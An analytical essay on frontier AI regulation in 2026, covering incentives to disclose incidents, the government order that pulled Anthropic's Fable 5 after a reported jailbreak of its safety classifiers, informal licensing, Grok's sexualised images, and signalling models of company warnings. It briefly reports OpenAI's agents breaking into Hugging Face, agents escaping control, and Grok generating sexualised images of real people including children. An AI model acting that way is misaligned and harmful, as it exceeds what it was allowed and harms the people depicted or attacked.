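Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or slip to January. The European Commission replied that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Some lawyers doubt that the AI Act applies, because it exempts research and both companies' incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents might still count as failures of risk assessment. If the lawyers are right, companies can admit such incidents at little legal risk in Europe, but the Act would have little force against an agent that escapes before release.

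Whether investigations discourage candour depends on what a company risks by keeping quiet. Let *F* be the cost of an incident that becomes known, including fines and lost business, *S* the extra penalty for having hidden it, and *q* the chance that a hidden incident comes out anyway. Disclosure costs *F*, while silence costs *q*(*F* + *S*) on average. A company that cares only about money will disclose when *S* is greater than *F*(1 − *q*)/*q*.

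| Chance that a hidden incident comes out | Extra penalty needed to make disclosure pay |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 times the cost of the incident |
| 25% | 3 times |
| 50% | Equal to it |
| 80% | A quarter of it |

An attack on another company probably belongs near the bottom of the table, because the victim may find out who did it. OpenAI would have taken a large risk by hiding its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. A near miss contained within the company belongs at the top, along with a dangerous capability that only the company's own staff have seen. Officials would also learn the most from voluntary disclosure in these cases, since they have no other way of hearing about them.

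California's fines for failing to report an incident are capped at $1 million, which is too little to outweigh the cost of a serious European investigation. Embedded evaluators would help by raising *q*, the chance of discovery. If they raised it from 10 to 50 percent, the extra penalty needed for failing to report would fall from nine times the cost of the incident to an amount equal to that cost.

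Regulators could also reduce penalties for companies that report their own incidents. The Commission already does this with cartels, where the first member to report can escape a fine entirely, but the AI Act sets up no comparable programme. If a company caught hiding an incident lost twice as much as one that disclosed it, a company would disclose only when discovery was more likely than not. Halving the loss for companies that report would lower that threshold to 25 percent. The discount would also reduce the penalty for carelessness, so it would suit near misses better than attacks that harmed someone.

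The European inquiry has not silenced either company so far. Both told US officials about the encryption weaknesses and then confirmed them publicly. But this is weak evidence about whether they would disclose incidents, because finding a flaw in someone else's mathematics is an achievement, and a company has much less to fear from announcing it than from admitting that it lost control of its own agents.

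## Releases that alarm officials

Officials can put off responding to an essay or a technical report, but once an alarming product is on sale, they may have to defend doing nothing. A developer that wanted regulation could in principle exploit this by releasing a dangerous model on purpose.

No frontier developer is known to have released a model to provoke regulation. A company with such a plan would hide it, so the best evidence is how the company behaves. Anthropic's Fable 5 drew the strongest government response of 2026. Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards before the launch, and it fought the restriction when it came. A developer that hoped to provoke a rule would have had little reason to do either.

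### The launch of Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave it only to approved organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending important software. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitored conversations and blocked requests that might help a cyberattacker.

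In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards. It also set the classifiers strictly so that fewer harmful requests would get through, although this meant blocking many harmless ones. Anthropic had said publicly that it still expected some users to find jailbreaks, ways of phrasing a request that make a model's safeguards fail.

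The government already had little trust in Anthropic. The company was in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models, and another had begun over who could use Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that officials had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad. Anthropic then told them it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Anthropic cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked, but the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out.

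The two sides disagree about whether the government accepted the launch. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told officials the date several times and heard no objection, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Administration officials complained in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that Anthropic had failed to honour the president's executive order on testing. The order was voluntary and a week old, and the framework it called for did not yet exist, so it is hard to see which of its terms Anthropic could have broken. Government testers had also spent some of the previous weeks trying to defeat Fable's safeguards.

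### The order of 12 June

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak within two days of the launch and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak, but Herrera and Nolan report that he also stressed his concern about the cyber abilities of every leading developer's models. Axios reports that at least five other companies contacted officials that evening and the next morning.

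An official said the administration tried to get Anthropic to "pause releasing" the models and failed. According to a fuller account the next day, officials spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to get the company to withdraw a model that was already public, so the request seems to have come after the launch. A source at Anthropic said the company was told on a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes, with no explanation of the threat. On the official's account, Anthropic refused a chance to act voluntarily, but on its source's account the company had little opportunity to find out what the government wanted.

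The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreigner, in any country, could use either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone by about 10 p.m. Its older models stayed available.

The worldwide shutdown was intentional. When Amodei realised what the letter would require, he called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who told him that the goal was to take the models offline, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). The government had used a power over exports to take an AI model off the American market in an afternoon, which no statute clearly allows. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", but Anthropic complied without challenging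 it in court.

### Whether the jailbreak justified the order

Anthropic disputed the government's reasons the same night. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak as little more than asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company said the flaws the model found were minor and already known, and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by frontier developers.

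Anthropic later tested the claim on other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. All eight other models Anthropic tried could do that too, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model. If these results are right, the order did not remove the demonstrated ability from the market.

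The company had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but some outside security experts supported it. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report, thought the response was far out of proportion to it. She said the researchers had asked the kinds of questions that people defending software need a model to answer. Other security experts wrote to the administration that rival models had the same weakness.

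Officials were more worried about what else might get past the safeguards. A bypass that exposes something harmless may lead someone to one that exposes Mythos's full abilities, and officials had less than a day to judge how likely that was. Anthropic answered that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour, though it expected that someone eventually would.

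The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the export limits. In *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the government acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* treats this motive as unconfirmed. Sources close to the administration also complained about Anthropic's attitude, and one said the order would never have happened if the company had taken the report seriously and paused access.

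These accounts leave it unclear whether the order was a response to the release, to the earlier quarrel over Mythos or to the company itself. That uncertainty is a serious problem for a developer thinking of provoking the government, because the same release from a company on better terms with the White House might have led to a phone call and a quiet fix.

### How Anthropic got its models back

Senior Anthropic engineers flew to Washington that weekend. According to a US official, they argued that the company had already fixed the problem, but CAISI and the NSA wanted more. Talks were still going on when Herrera and Nolan's account appeared on 18 June. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies on 26 June. Commerce lifted all the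 controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupts more ordinary programming work. It had also accepted three conditions, which Sobhan (2026) lists in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*:

- It would look for security risks and deal with them.
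- It would work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models.
- It would report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. This gives the government influence over one company's future releases, without a published rule or an end date.

Anthropic also promised to give government testers early access to major new models and their safeguards, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it began writing a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would score how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's jailbreak would have scored very low on the first measure, so an agreed scale might have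 prevented the June order. It could also make future interventions rarer and more consistent.

Neither the order nor the settlement limited training, though Anthropic's research may have slowed for a few weeks because its foreign employees lost access. European politicians called the shutdown an American "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI. If Europe succeeds, any future slowdown will have to cover one more developer.

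### Whether the order created a licensing regime

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the order set a precedent that companies need government permission to release a frontier model. An administration official said at the time that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass Mythos, but that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration.

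If so, Anthropic's release would have unintentionally brought its competitors under a common restriction. The best test is how the government treated later releases.

| Model | Government's part | How the release went |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, June | Order after launch | Offline for 19 days |
| GPT-5.6, June | Request before launch | Limited to cleared customers for 13 days |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | No reported request | Limited at first, with wider access promised within days |
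| Gemini 4 Argon, September | Voluntary testing process | Limited at first, with no date for wider access |

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 fits the claim best. The US government asked OpenAI to limit the model's release, the first time it had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI gave the government customers' names, and the government responded with its views. In *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report that the company described its cooperation as voluntary but said it did not want the arrangement to become the "long-term default".

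OpenAI released the model to the public after CAISI had tested it and the company had sent technical experts to Washington. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described this as a green light, a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted". That is legally correct, since the June executive order rules out mandatory licensing. But OpenAI had just seen what happened to a competitor that kept its model online after officials objected.

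Even so, the Fable order may not have caused the request to OpenAI. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities, and that OpenAI was already working with officials on the release before the order. The discovery of those abilities in April alarmed officials well before Fable came out, and it could explain the government's treatment of both companies.

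The September releases are harder to explain this way. GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "critical" for cyber capability, so a licensing system based on danger should have treated it more strictly than GPT-5.6. Yet Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying customers would get Astra within days of its first users, and that OpenAI had itself slowed the release to add safety tests. Officials may have grown more comfortable with such models over the summer, or they may have made their requests privately.

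According to *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026), Google first gave Gemini 4 Argon only to a group of trusted cyber defenders and took part in the government's voluntary process. This looks much like OpenAI's launch in June, but there is no report that the government pressured Google. In May, a month before the Fable order, Google had agreed to let CAISI test its models, so it might have launched Argon this way even without the order.

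Some delays do not involve the government. Google's chief executive had promised a major model for June, but it did not appear. Outlook Business attributes the delay to results that fell short of the company's expectations. Using late releases to measure regulation would wrongly count this one.

The current arrangement is therefore weaker than a licensing regime. An applicant for a licence can normally read the criteria, get a decision and appeal against it. The testing framework was still unpublished on 10 September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported, and companies have no formal way to appeal. It is also unclear what would happen to a company that refused to take part, because OpenAI and Google both cooperated. Since June, American developers have had good reason to consult the White House before releasing their most capable models. This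 has delayed releases by days or weeks, but developers have remained free to train their next models in the meantime.

### Grok's sexualised images

An earlier scandal led to clearer rules. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to edit photographs of real women and children to show them in underwear or sexual poses. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

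xAI first limited the feature to paying users and later blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January 2026. Britain's communications regulator, California's attorney general and the European Commission opened investigations of X or xAI. All of these measures were aimed at the company that had caused the trouble.

Other measures went further. Britain brought into force an offence of creating intimate images of adults without their consent, whichever company's tool is used, and ministers promised to outlaw tools designed to undress people in photographs. In May, EU negotiators agreed to amend the AI Act to ban AI systems that produce such images. The US Senate unanimously passed a bill that would let victims sue the people responsible.

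So one developer's release helped bring about rules that also cover its competitors. This was easier than imposing a slowdown would be, for two reasons. The British Parliament had already created the new offence in 2025, and the scandal mainly hurried ministers into using it. The remedy also cost the rest of the industry little, because few companies earn much from tools that undress strangers in images. The rules leave developers free to build more capable models as fast as before.

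xAI had not wanted any of this. It had released a permissive product to attract users, and Elon Musk, its owner, accused critics of looking for an excuse for censorship.

### Four provocations outside AI

Companies in other industries have also alarmed governments into making rules. In the four cases below, the company that caused the alarm was not trying to get its industry restricted.

| What the company did | Rule that followed | Whom it covered | What happened to the company |
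|---|---|---|---|
| Mattel recalled about 20 million toys in 2007 over lead paint and loose magnets | US product safety law of 2008, with strict lead limits and compulsory testing | Everyone selling children's products in the US | Paid a $2.3 million federal penalty, then won approval to use its own laboratories |
| Planktos planned in 2007 to feed plankton with iron and sell carbon credits | 2008 resolution by the parties to the London treaties on dumping at sea, allowing only research | Member countries, without legal force | Ran out of money and stopped in 2008 |
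| Make Sunsets released balloons of sulphur dioxide in Mexico in 2022 to reflect sunlight | Ban announced by Mexico in January 2023, with no clear record of enactment | Everyone in Mexico, if enacted | Continued in the US |
| Facebook announced Libra, a global digital currency, in 2019 | EU law of 2023 and US law of 2025 on stablecoins, digital tokens tied to ordinary money | All issuers in each market | Never launched it, and its partners sold the technology in 2022 |

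Mattel fared best of the companies that provoked regulation. The law took only a year to pass, and it covered imported toys as well as American ones, so foreign manufacturers could not gain by ignoring it. A rule on AI training would not constrain foreign developers in the same way, because they can train models without selling anything in the United States.

The new testing duties also burdened small toymakers more than Mattel. A $500 test adds 50 cents to the cost of each toy in a batch of 1,000, but only half a cent in a batch of 100,000. Complaints from small producers led Congress to ease the rules for them in 2011. The recalls were expensive and embarrassing for Mattel, and nobody has shown that the company wanted them, though the outcome might raise that suspicion.

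Regulation took much longer in Libra's case. The EU's rules on stablecoins applied from June 2024, five years after Libra was announced, and the American law came a year later. Informal pressure stopped the project sooner. Finance ministers and central banks objected, and within four months of the announcement Visa, Mastercard and PayPal had left. An AI developer has fewer partners that officials can scare away, though it depends on a handful of cloud and chip companies.

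Planktos never carried out its plan, but the announcement alone worried scientists and governments, and the resolution followed within about 18 months. The resolution carried no penalties, and it did not stop Planktos's founder from advising a 2012 project that put about 100 tonnes of iron compound into the sea off western Canada. The treaty's members adopted a binding version in 2013, but too few countries have ratified it for it to take effect.

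Make Sunsets comes closest to deliberate provocation. Its co-founder, Luke Iseman, told MIT Technology Review that the launches were partly meant to provoke. He wanted more work on cooling the planet, but a government announced a ban instead, which shows that a provoker can start a debate without having much influence over the outcome.

The four cases show that a company can alarm officials before it has a finished product. Facebook and Planktos did so by publishing plans, when the projects could still be stopped. The cases can't show how often provocation works, since all four were picked because governments reacted. Many alarming products lead to no rule, and few people remember them.

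### The case against provoking on purpose

Someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe might defend a deliberate provocation as the lesser harm. If a frightening release lowered the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save, on average, eight million of the eight billion people alive. By this reasoning, a company could justify a release that it expected to kill a million people, even though it had only guessed how much the release would reduce the risk. An executive who trusts such a calculation can justify almost anything, and a company that already thinks its judgment is better than its rivals' is poorly suited to check it.

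The developer also can't control how much harm it causes. It might intend a scare over a few hacked websites and instead help someone shut down a hospital. It can switch off a model that it hosts, but it can't take back what attackers have learned from it. If it has published the model's weights, it can't withdraw the model either. Like the women and children in Grok's images, the victims would not have agreed to take part.

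A developer can usually show officials that a model is dangerous without releasing it. It can let government testers use the model with its safeguards removed, or use it to attack a copy of a hospital's network while officials watch. It can also announce a planned release and invite objections, as Facebook in effect did with Libra. These methods provide nearly all the evidence that a release would. A release may still frighten officials more, but it would do so by putting the public in danger, which is why it is wrong.

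A deliberate release would also weaken the company's legal position. After an accident, a developer can argue that it took reasonable care. But if its emails showed that it wanted the model to cause alarm, a court could find that it knowingly disregarded other people's safety, which can justify punitive damages. Insurers generally refuse to pay for harm that a customer intended. California's SB 53 forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, and a company would struggle to carry out such a plan while telling the truth about it.

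The plan would be hard to keep secret in any case. Many employees work on a major release, and some would object to weakening the safeguards or notice that someone had weakened them. Officials who learned of the plan would have reason to doubt everything the company had said about danger, including its true warnings. An administration official told Axios "They screwed us" after a release in June 2026, even though Anthropic had spent weeks trying to make that release safe.

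Even a company that ignored all of this and cared only about its own position would need unusually good odds to gain from a provocation. In the payoff table at the start, each company gets 2 when both race and 3 when both slow, while a company restrained alone gets 0. Let *p* be the chance that a provocation leads to a rule for everyone and *q* the chance that it leads to an order against the provoker alone. If both companies otherwise keep racing, the provoker's expected payoff is 3*p* + 2(1 − *p* − *q*), which equals 2 + *p* − 2*q*. This exceeds the 2 it gets from racing only if a general rule is more than twice as likely as a targeted order.

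The numbers are illustrative, and an order that lasts 18 days costs much less than a permanent one. But a dangerous release makes a targeted order unusually easy, because it gives officials a particular product to remove and a company to blame. Officials can issue such an order in a day, while a rule for the whole industry would probably need an act of Congress.

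## What makes a company's alarm believable

When a company warns of danger and asks for a rule, officials have to judge whether the company is sincere and whether it is right. The company knows far more about its models than they do, and it might profit from the rule. Economists worked out the basic logic of this problem in the early 1980s.

### What talk can convey

Cheap talk is a statement that a speaker can make without spending or risking anything, and that a dishonest speaker could make as easily as an honest one. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something and a receiver who acts on the sender's message. The sender divides the possibilities into ranges and tells the receiver only which range the truth falls in. The paper also shows that messages can convey more when the two sides want similar things. According to lecture notes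 from MIT OpenCourseWare, full honesty is possible if both sides want the same outcome, and talk is useless if one side's gain is the other's loss.

Suppose the danger from AI is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. The regulator wants a rule exactly as strict as the danger warrants, while the company wants it 10 points stricter. The company can't credibly report an exact number, because the regulator knows that it would exaggerate. It can credibly say only whether the danger is above or below 30. The regulator responds with a rule at the middle of the reported range, which is 15 for "below 30" and 65 for "above 30". If the danger is exactly 30, the company wants a rule of 40, midway between 15 and 65. It therefore prefers 15 when the danger is lower and 65 when the danger is higher, so it has no reason to lie. If the company wanted a rule 25 or more points stricter than the regulator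 did, it couldn't credibly tell the regulator anything about the danger.

In this example the company's reassurance is more precise than its alarm. "Below 30" covers a narrow range, while "above 30" covers everything from a moderate problem to a catastrophe. A developer that officials know to favour strict rules will therefore struggle to convince them, by words alone, that a danger is extreme. (When it vouches for its own products, it has the opposite motive, because it wants to sell them.)

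### What a regulator should infer from a warning

Suppose a regulator puts the chance of serious danger at 20 percent and will act only if its estimate rises above 50 percent. Companies always warn when there is danger, but they also warn half the time when there is none. In 100 such situations, the regulator would hear 20 true warnings and 40 false ones. Only 20 of the 60 warnings are right, so a warning raises the estimate to 33 percent and the regulator does nothing.

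A costly signal is an act that persuades because it requires a sacrifice an insincere company would be unwilling to make. If companies backed their warnings with an act they would take only 5 percent of the time when there is no danger, the regulator would see 4 false alarms from 80 safe cases, alongside 20 true alarms. Its estimate of the probability of danger after an alarm would rise to 83 percent, and it would act.

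| How often companies raise the alarm when there is no danger | Regulator's estimate after an alarm |
|---|---|
| Always | 20% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 25% | 50% |
| 5% | 83% |

A sacrifice makes a company's alarm more believable only if it deters insincere companies more than sincere ones. If it deterred half the companies that face real danger and half of those that don't, the regulator would see 10 true alarms and 20 false ones, and its estimate of the chance that an alarm is true would still be 33 percent. Slowing down deters insincere companies more to some extent, because every company that slows down loses time, but only one that believes in the danger expects a lower risk of disaster in return.

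A sincere company can also be wrong. Suppose every company is honest, but their scientists notice 90 percent of real dangers and see danger in 20 percent of the cases where there is none. If the danger is real in 20 of 100 cases, the regulator would hear 18 true alarms and 16 false ones, so it would estimate a 53 percent chance that any one alarm is true. That would barely be enough to make it act, even though every company is honest. The companies couldn't correct their scientists' mistakes by making sacrifices to show they are sincere.

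More warnings help if they are independent. If companies warn falsely half the time, two independent warnings raise the estimate to 50 percent and three raise it to 67 percent. But Altman and Musk endorsed Amodei's September essay within hours of reading it, and both run companies that the same rule might help, so officials shouldn't count their endorsements as independent warnings.

Jacob Coxon resigned after three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026). His resignation is better evidence of sincerity than a company's alarm, because he gave up his job and had no competitors to hold back. He could still be mistaken about the danger.

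### How a company can profit from a rule that binds it

Officials have good reason to suspect a company that asks for regulation. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains that a company can profit by making its competitors less efficient, even if they stay in business. This is easier than cutting prices until rivals give up, because the company doesn't have to lose money first. For instance, a compulsory product standard may shut rivals out at almost no cost to the company that wants it.

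In one economic model, a dominant company competes with many small ones. A rule raises the small companies' costs, so they sell less and the market price rises. The dominant company gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost does. Suppose a safety rule adds $2 to the leader's cost of serving each customer and $6 to its rivals'. If the price rises by $3, the leader earns an extra dollar from every customer it keeps.

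Such rules still need public support. In the 1970s the economist Bruce Yandle reviewed proposed US regulations and was surprised to find that some companies feared he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) explains this with the laws that closed American bars on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws for moral reasons, while bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, supported them because they shut down the competition. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass laws that also made the bootleggers richer.

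A danger can be real even if the company warning about it would gain from regulation, just as the Baptists could be right about alcohol even though bootleggers profited from restrictions on it. An official who learns of such a gain should discount the company's word and look harder at the rule's details. An AI developer is an awkward case because it can be both Baptist and bootlegger, sincerely worried about the danger and also likely to profit from the rule.

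### Complying early to bind rivals

A company can also follow a rule before regulators impose it, to show them that other companies could follow it too. Denicolò (2008), in *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*, works out when this succeeds. Two firms can each use a dirty technology or a clean one that costs more, and only they know how much more. One firm, the leader, is better at using the clean technology. It chooses whether to switch early, and the government then decides whether to make both firms switch.

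Denicolò shows that three conditions have to hold for the leader to use an early switch as a signal:

- The leader gains from the rule even if the clean technology is expensive, because its rival suffers more. Its assurance that the technology is cheap is therefore cheap talk.
- The rule benefits society only if the technology is cheap.
- The government begins too pessimistic about the cost to impose the rule without new evidence.

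The leader's choice then depends on how much it values profits under the rule compared with profits before it. If it values profits under the rule little, it never switches early. If it values them moderately, it switches early only when the technology is cheap, so the government can rely on the signal. If it values them highly, it may switch even when the technology is expensive, just to get the rule. The government can then impose a rule that does more harm than good.

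The next table uses the numbers from one of Denicolò's examples, in which the clean technology is expensive. Each firm earns a profit of 100 when both use the dirty technology.

| | Both dirty | Only the leader clean | Rule makes both clean | Same rule, after the leader shares its technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's profit | 100 | 56 | 127 | 77 |
| Rival's profit | 100 | 127 | 14 | 77 |

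Switching early reduces the leader's earnings by 44, but under the rule it earns 27 more than it did before switching. The early switch is therefore worthwhile only if the period under the rule counts for at least 1.65 times as much as the period before it, a ratio calculated from the unrounded figures.

In AI, a law may last much longer than a voluntary gesture. If the gesture lasted six weeks and the law three years, the period under the law would count 26 times as much. With these payoffs, a company that cared only about profit would make the gesture even if it had just a 7 percent chance of bringing about the law. The payoffs come from an invented market, but they show why officials should compare what a company gives up with what it could gain.

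Denicolò's real examples include the oil company Arco, which developed a cleaner gasoline in the 1980s and asked California to base its standards on it. The state introduced strict rules in 1992 despite the oil industry association's opposition. A few companies then came to control more of the market, which suggests that Arco may have gained at its rivals' expense, as DuPont did from limits on ozone-depleting chemicals.

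The government in this model is unsure about the cost of compliance, not about the danger. When Anthropic lets evaluators in or delays training and stays in business, it gives officials good evidence that its competitors could do the same, but weaker evidence that anyone needs to.

Companies may also show restraint to please customers or to head off a stricter law. A company that wants a law will lobby for it, unlike one trying to head it off, so officials can learn something by comparing a company's public restraint with what its lobbyists request. This is one reason the leaked draft bill hurt Anthropic's credibility.

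### Anthropic's dropped promise to pause

In the 2023 first version of its safety policy, Anthropic promised to stop developing a model if it could not put adequate protections in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. A company that kept such a promise could lose its position in the market, so the promise was potentially a strong signal. Anthropic removed the promise on 24 February 2026.

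In the new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still promises to delay development in two situations:

- If Anthropic is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
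- If every competitor with such a model can make that case, Anthropic will wait until its own protections are at least as good.

Neither promise covers a close race against a careless competitor. Yet Amodei describes American frontier developers as rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic is usually in a close race, which is also when a delay would hurt the company most.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. Government had moved slowly and was putting competitiveness ahead of safety. No single company could provide some of the protections needed, such as security that could stop the most capable spies from stealing a model. Tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. In biology, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk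 was high. Longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had appeared. If a company's own experts can't tell how dangerous a model is, officials have little reason to be confident in the company's alarm.

A promise is persuasive because the company can't easily get out of it. But Semafor quotes a board member who preferred flexibility to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders thought that Anthropic had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything.

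The change is evidence of Anthropic's candour. The company considered keeping the promise and defining the stricter safety levels so loosely that it would always comply, but decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy. But being open about dropping a burdensome promise doesn't show that a company would keep one, and officials will reasonably give less weight to Anthropic's next promise.

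### Offers to slow if others do

In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other frontier developers verifiably did the same (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*).

A sincere company in a prisoner's dilemma should offer to slow down if its rivals do, because it prefers mutual restraint to a race, but an insincere company can make the same offer, since it loses nothing unless the others accept. Anthropic wanted several well-funded labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, which makes acceptance unlikely. If the chance of acceptance is 2 percent, a slowdown that would cost the company $10 billion has an expected cost of $200 million, or less if the company might break its word. Anthropic also wrote that it "expected" to slow down, which is weaker than a promise.

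Officials would have more reason to believe a company's offer to slow down if the company were behind, because it would be giving up some of its chance to catch up. If everyone slows equally, the leader keeps its lead. Karpf notes that Anthropic was beating OpenAI, had made a profit for two consecutive quarters, and was promoting a potential market of $30 trillion.

Conditional offers are still useful because they let officials answer the claim that the industry would never accept a slowdown. A company that has made one in public will also find it embarrassing to reject a workable agreement. More detail could make an offer more convincing. Anthropic acknowledged that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. If Anthropic published its own answers and named the rivals it was waiting for, it would have fewer excuses for not pausing once those rivals agreed.

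### Pauses and delays

OpenAI paused its model training after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The pause set OpenAI back regardless of what its rivals did, but almost any company would stop to look for the fault after such an accident, if only to limit its legal liability. The pause is therefore good evidence that OpenAI took the incident seriously but weak evidence that it thought the whole industry was moving too fast, especially since it still released GPT-6 Astra in early September.

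Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model is harder to dismiss. Lotz reports that, according to Amodei, the company had acted without any security incident or credible concern about one. It mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if necessary. A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead over rivals.

Outsiders can't easily verify the sacrifice, though. They don't know when Anthropic originally planned to start, and companies postpone models for ordinary commercial and technical reasons. The company's 14-day wait before using a new model for capabilities research is an even weaker signal, because an insincere company could easily give up a few days of progress.

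### What embedded evaluators add

An outsider with access to a company's records could confirm the delay and the reasons for it. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk, in which a speaker can lie freely, with verifiable disclosure, in which the speaker can withhold facts but can't lie about them. Embedded evaluators move a company towards verifiable disclosure.

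A company that wants a strict rule has every reason to show officials its most alarming results. If it withholds some results, officials can infer that those were less alarming, but only if they know the results exist. An evaluator inside the company can tell officials that they do.

Suppose an evaluator reports danger 90 percent of the time when it is real and 10 percent of the time when it isn't. A report of danger would by itself raise the regulator's estimate from 20 to 69 percent. If an ordinary warning from the company had already raised the estimate to 33 percent, the evaluator's report would raise it to 82 percent. This is almost as persuasive as the costly act in the earlier example, and the regulator doesn't have to guess the company's motives.

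But the evaluator has to be independent. If it depended on the company for its income and reported danger 45 percent of the time when there was none, the same report would raise the estimate from 33 percent to only 50 percent, and the regulator still wouldn't act. The evaluator also has to be free to speak. Anthropic's policy allows the outside reviewers of its risk reports to publish their findings, apart from confidential information such as a model's design. Embedded evaluators need at least as much freedom, because officials learn nothing from an inspector who reports only to the company.

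### The critics' case

Many critics think the companies' conduct contradicts their warnings. If the signers of the July petition believe in the danger, they could stop building the technology. Häggström compares Amodei to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85, when he ought to stop the car.

Other critics see the warnings as advertising. A company that says its model could break into a hospital's computers is also telling customers how capable the model is. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) calls existential risk Anthropic's marketing department and compares the word "frontier" to a moat that keeps competitors out. If warnings attract customers, companies will issue them even when there is no danger, and officials should give them little weight. But this criticism conflicts with the demand that companies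 stop, because nobody needs to stop if the danger is only a sales pitch.

The charge of regulatory capture, that regulation serves the companies it covers instead of the public, is stronger against some rules than others. Safety tests would burden small developers more than large ones, as product tests did with toymakers. A duty to protect model weights would require little change from Anthropic, which already keeps its weights secret, but could ruin a company that gives its weights away. The French developer Mistral, which publishes its weights, complained in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that a safety report had penalised open-source efforts. It also warned against a few companies deciding privately what is safe for everyone else.

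Amodei's proposed law partly answers this charge because it would cover only companies at or near the frontier. Small start-ups would be exempt, though one that caught up would face the full cost just as it became a serious competitor. A speed limit is less open to the charge than testing, because it mainly restricts the companies with the most capable models. But it might still benefit the leaders if it let them all spend less on training while keeping their customers. Salop and Scheffman point out that higher costs can raise a whole industry's profits when newcomers find it hard to enter.

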